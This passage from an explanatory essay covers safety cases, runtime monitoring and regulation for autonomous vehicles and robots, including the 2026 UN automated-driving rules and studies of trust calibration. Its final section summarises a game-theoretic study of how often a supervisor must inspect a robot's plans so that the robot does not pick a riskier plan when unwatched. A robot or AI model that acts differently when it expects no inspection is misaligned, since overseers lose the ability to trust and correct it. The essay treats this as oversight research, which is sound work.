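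4. The contract covers the ways in which the hauler could hurt someone. The evidence is a hazard analysis, together with reports of accidents and near misses.

If any step fails, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the evidence for the other steps is strong. A clean record mostly supports step 2. It gives little support to step 4, because a clause missing from the contract never triggers an alarm, and none to step 3, because a fallback that has never been used hasn't been shown to work. A fleet with no alarms therefore needs deliberate tests of its fallback more than a fleet with occasional alarms does.

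### Moving part of certification to run time

A conventional safety case is finished before the machine goes to work, but its assumptions can fail at any time afterwards. Rushby proposed letting the machine check some of them during operation. He writes each part of the argument as a theorem:

A₁, ..., Aₙ, S ⊢ R

in words, the requirement R follows from the design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Once engineers have written the assumptions in this form, existing tools can turn many of them into monitors. Rushby called the result "runtime certification", and he meant it to add to the work done before deployment, not to replace it.

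An in-flight incident shows the limits of monitoring assumptions at run time. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart program was written on the assumption that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random readings. A monitor for that assumption would have had to identify the faulty accelerometers, and if the aircraft could always do that, it would not have had the problem.

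For such cases, Rushby suggests monitoring whether the software behaves as it did during testing. The description of normal behaviour has to come from test runs, because one extracted from the code would include its bugs. An alarm may mean only that the testers missed a harmless case, so the best response is often to log the alarm. Engineers can then use the log to decide which cases to test next.

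Rushby also argues that monitors should check safety claims about the whole system instead of requirements for individual programs, because critical aircraft software nearly always meets its requirements. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying over Europe stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was healthier. The one it chose computed the correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. The backup did not start because the computers had not both reported failure. The low-level requirements were wrong, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem, but monitoring a simple rule for the whole system, such as "the fuel pumps activate at least once an hour", could have.

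Fisher and colleagues developed a related idea for robots in 2018, which they called "self-certification". Despite the name, people still certify the robot in the usual way, and the robot then checks whether it is still within its certified limits. It does not certify itself again after leaving them.

To do this, the robot needs a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from its safety case, and a self model, which describes its parts and how they should behave. If a sensor should send 20 readings a second and sends only 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor has a fault and then rely on other sensors, change its task or tell an operator. Wrong readings sent at the right rate are harder to notice. The robot can detect them only if the self model also describes what plausible readings look like.

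Fisher and colleagues also warn that certification is a legal assessment and does not guarantee safety. The certifying authority has judged the risk acceptable, often on the assumption that engineers could list all the hazards beforehand. If they missed one, a robot may be unsafe even while it stays within its certified limits.

### A safety case that follows its proofs

Keeping a safety case up to date is mostly manual work, and the document can easily keep citing a proof about an older version of the machine. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a tool that connects the safety argument to the formal checks. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down if the dose rate exceeds one threshold, halts and waits for someone to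 retrieve it if the rate exceeds a higher one, and ends its mission if the battery runs low.

The researchers check the robot's logic with one model checker and calculate the probabilities of different outcomes with another, called PRISM. The tool turns PRISM's properties and results into a diagram of claims and evidence. When an engineer changes a property or gets a new result, the tool redraws the affected part of the diagram. Engineers still have to link the first model checker's results by hand.

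The wider plan extends this to the system in operation. Each claim in the diagram can carry a condition for a monitor to check or a minimum confidence level, such as 0.95. If the condition fails or confidence drops below the minimum, the claim reopens. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking into account how critical each claim is and how much the new evidence would cost.

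Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, and the robot is an illustrative scenario, so nobody has yet tested whether reopening claims works in practice. The tool also keeps an argument current without checking whether it is a good one. For example, the robot halts where the radiation is too strong and stays there until help comes, but a redrawn diagram of that design would look as neat as one of a better design.

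### Indicators that test the argument itself

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes a similar connection through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the hauler's safety case claims that at most one radio command in 10,000 takes longer than the permitted 50 milliseconds to arrive. The indicator is the share of late commands. If it rises to one in 2,000, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair, even if no hauler has come near anyone.

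This makes a violation useful long before an accident. A violation also differs from an ordinary monitor alarm, because a single late command breaks the contract's assumption at that moment without disproving the claim about frequency.

Engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. Leading indicators provide far more data, but that data is useful only if the indicators are connected with crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research on this connection to the UN working group in October 2026. The researchers used SHRP2, a large recording of ordinary human driving in the United States, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They scored how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883,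 and the time to collision 0.832.

A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This is good enough for comparing fleets or months but poor for judging single events. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal stretches, which is roughly what such a score allows. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, the indicator raises about 2,000 false alarms for each crash. The data also come from human drivers, and driverless cars may crash for different reasons.

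### What the UN rules require

The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving also rely on safety cases. They consist of two texts with a shared technical basis (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law.

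The United Nations (2026) still calls Regulation 185 a draft in its formal notice of 30 July, which followed the June 2026 vote. The regulation will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run an audited process for managing safety over the system's whole life |
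| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human |
| Event recording | Fit a system that stores safety-relevant data and keeps them available for oversight |
| In-service monitoring | Keep measuring how the cars perform on the road |
| Reportable occurrences | Tell the authorities about significant safety events |

A national approval authority, or an assessor under the other agreement, reviews the safety case. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The simulation tools must also meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the responsible UN forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail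 criteria, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

Under the draft reviewed by Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, manufacturers give timely notice of critical occurrences, follow with short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends.

It is hard to define which events belong in these reports. The draft tied some reporting thresholds to the triggers of a vehicle's event data recorder. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, object that several of these triggers are unreliable signs of a crash in trucks and buses. They consider one trigger, which responds to sudden deceleration, too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months.

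Another dispute is about performance problems that have not caused a crash. In May 2026, SAE proposed that the guidance count such a problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This would keep trivial faults out of the reports. But there is little data on how often a new problem occurs, so a strict reading could delay the reports that regulators most need.

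In October, governments called for further changes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent and found requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, such as the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. It also wants leading indicators, recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, and a direct way for reported findings to lead to a review of the approval. This last proposal would matter most, because without it reports could document a problem but not change the approval.

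### Objections to manufacturers' own evidence

Manufacturers write the safety case, choose most of the tests and collect the data from the road. Consumer Reports supports the UN approach in principle but warns that, without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". To prevent this, it asks for evaluation by the US road safety agency NHTSA, independent experts or some other effective means. It also considers it insufficient to compare a system with a competent and careful human driver until someone defines how to measure that comparison.

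The objection is strongest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes after they are on the road. Under Regulation 185, an authority must review the case before approval, but reviewers depend on what the manufacturer shows them and may lack the staff or skill to challenge it.

Regulators still have good reasons to use manufacturers' evidence. Only the manufacturer has the full software and the fleet's logs, and a fixed public test would cover few situations and give companies a reason to tune their cars to it. A better remedy is to give outside reviewers the raw traces as well as the verdicts, so that they could run their own monitors, with their own contracts, over the same drives. This would expose a missing clause or a badly chosen assumption in the manufacturer's contract, but not a sensor that recorded the wrong thing.

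Consumer Reports also wants crash reports to include the miles driven, because without the mileage, ten crashes in a million miles look the same as ten in 100 million. The reports should also state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a system had failed and whether remote staff were involved. In the organisation's January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

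New designs will make reviews harder. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include decisions that reviewers can't inspect, behaviour they can't reproduce and accidents whose cause they can't trace. A monitor can still check what such a car does, but there is less evidence to explain why it would keep behaving well.

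For now, the United States is working on voluntary guidance. NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and data reporting.

### Does showing the evidence improve people's trust?

Even good evidence about a machine helps the people near it only if it affects when they rely on the machine. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty flight instructors flew a simulator with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence level. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, switched to a different response more readily when their first one did not work, and estimated the program's accuracy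 better.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) found a similar result for cars in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. In a simulated drive through snow, 59 drivers used an automated car, and some saw a display of how well the car could cope. Those who saw the display trusted the car less and took over faster when they had to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. Their lower trust was an improvement because the snow limited what the car could do.

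A clean compliance record, like the overall figure that the first group of pilots had, shows how the machine does on average but not whether to rely on it now. A live display showing that an assumption has just failed would be closer to what helped in both experiments, though neither experiment tested verdicts on a formal contract.

The evidence for explanations is weaker. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict other people's incomes with help from a program. Showing the program's confidence in each prediction brought people's trust closer to the program's actual accuracy, but explaining which facts had influenced the prediction did not. The improvement in trust did not make the final decisions more accurate. Predicting incomes is very different from standing next to a robot,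 so the study is only a reason not to assume that explanations help.

People may also ignore robot failures they have seen. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 people to a room and then set off a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. A display of past violations might have little effect in an emergency, so a robot that has broken its contract should stop giving directions.

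### How often does a person need to check?

A supervisor can't watch a robot all day without neglecting other work. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) uses game theory to work out how much monitoring is enough. The robot can choose a safe plan that every possible supervisor would accept or a less demanding one that only some would accept, and it doesn't know which kind of supervisor it has. If the supervisor sees an unacceptable plan and stops it, the robot incurs a penalty for failing at its task.

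Suppose the supervisor either inspects a plan before the robot starts or doesn't look at all, and planning itself costs nothing. From the costs in the paper, a robot that minimises its expected cost will keep to the safe plan if the probability q of an inspection satisfies

q ≥ (C_s − C_r) / ((1 − r)·(P − C_r))

where C_s and C_r are the costs of the safe and the risky plan, r is the share of possible supervisors who would accept the risky one, and P is the penalty, which must be larger than C_r. If the plans cost 10 and 6, the penalty is 26 and one supervisor in five would accept the risky plan, then q is 4/(0.8 × 20) = 0.25. Inspecting a quarter of the plans at random is enough.

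If four in five supervisors would accept the risky plan, a strict supervisor has to inspect every plan (q = 1). Above that share, even constant inspection doesn't deter the robot, because its supervisor will usually accept the plan. Deterring it then takes a larger penalty, or a rule can remove the risky plan from its options.

Sengupta and colleagues also studied how people supervise without advice. Some avoided risk and watched closely, while others cut their monitoring time, hoping to save effort. Many divided their time between monitoring and other tasks, and participants said they would prefer software that calculated a good strategy for them.

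The calculation applies only to a robot that considers the chance of an inspection when it plans, and the model assumes that the robot carries out the plan it showed. Most controllers in cars and haulers do not reason about inspections, and a worn brake fails whether or not anyone is watching. For those machines, occasional checks do not deter violations and only provide a sample. If a person reviews a random quarter of the fleet's 100,000 hours and finds no violation, the review supports an upper bound of 12 violations per 100,000 hours, four times the bound from a monitor that checked every hour and found none.
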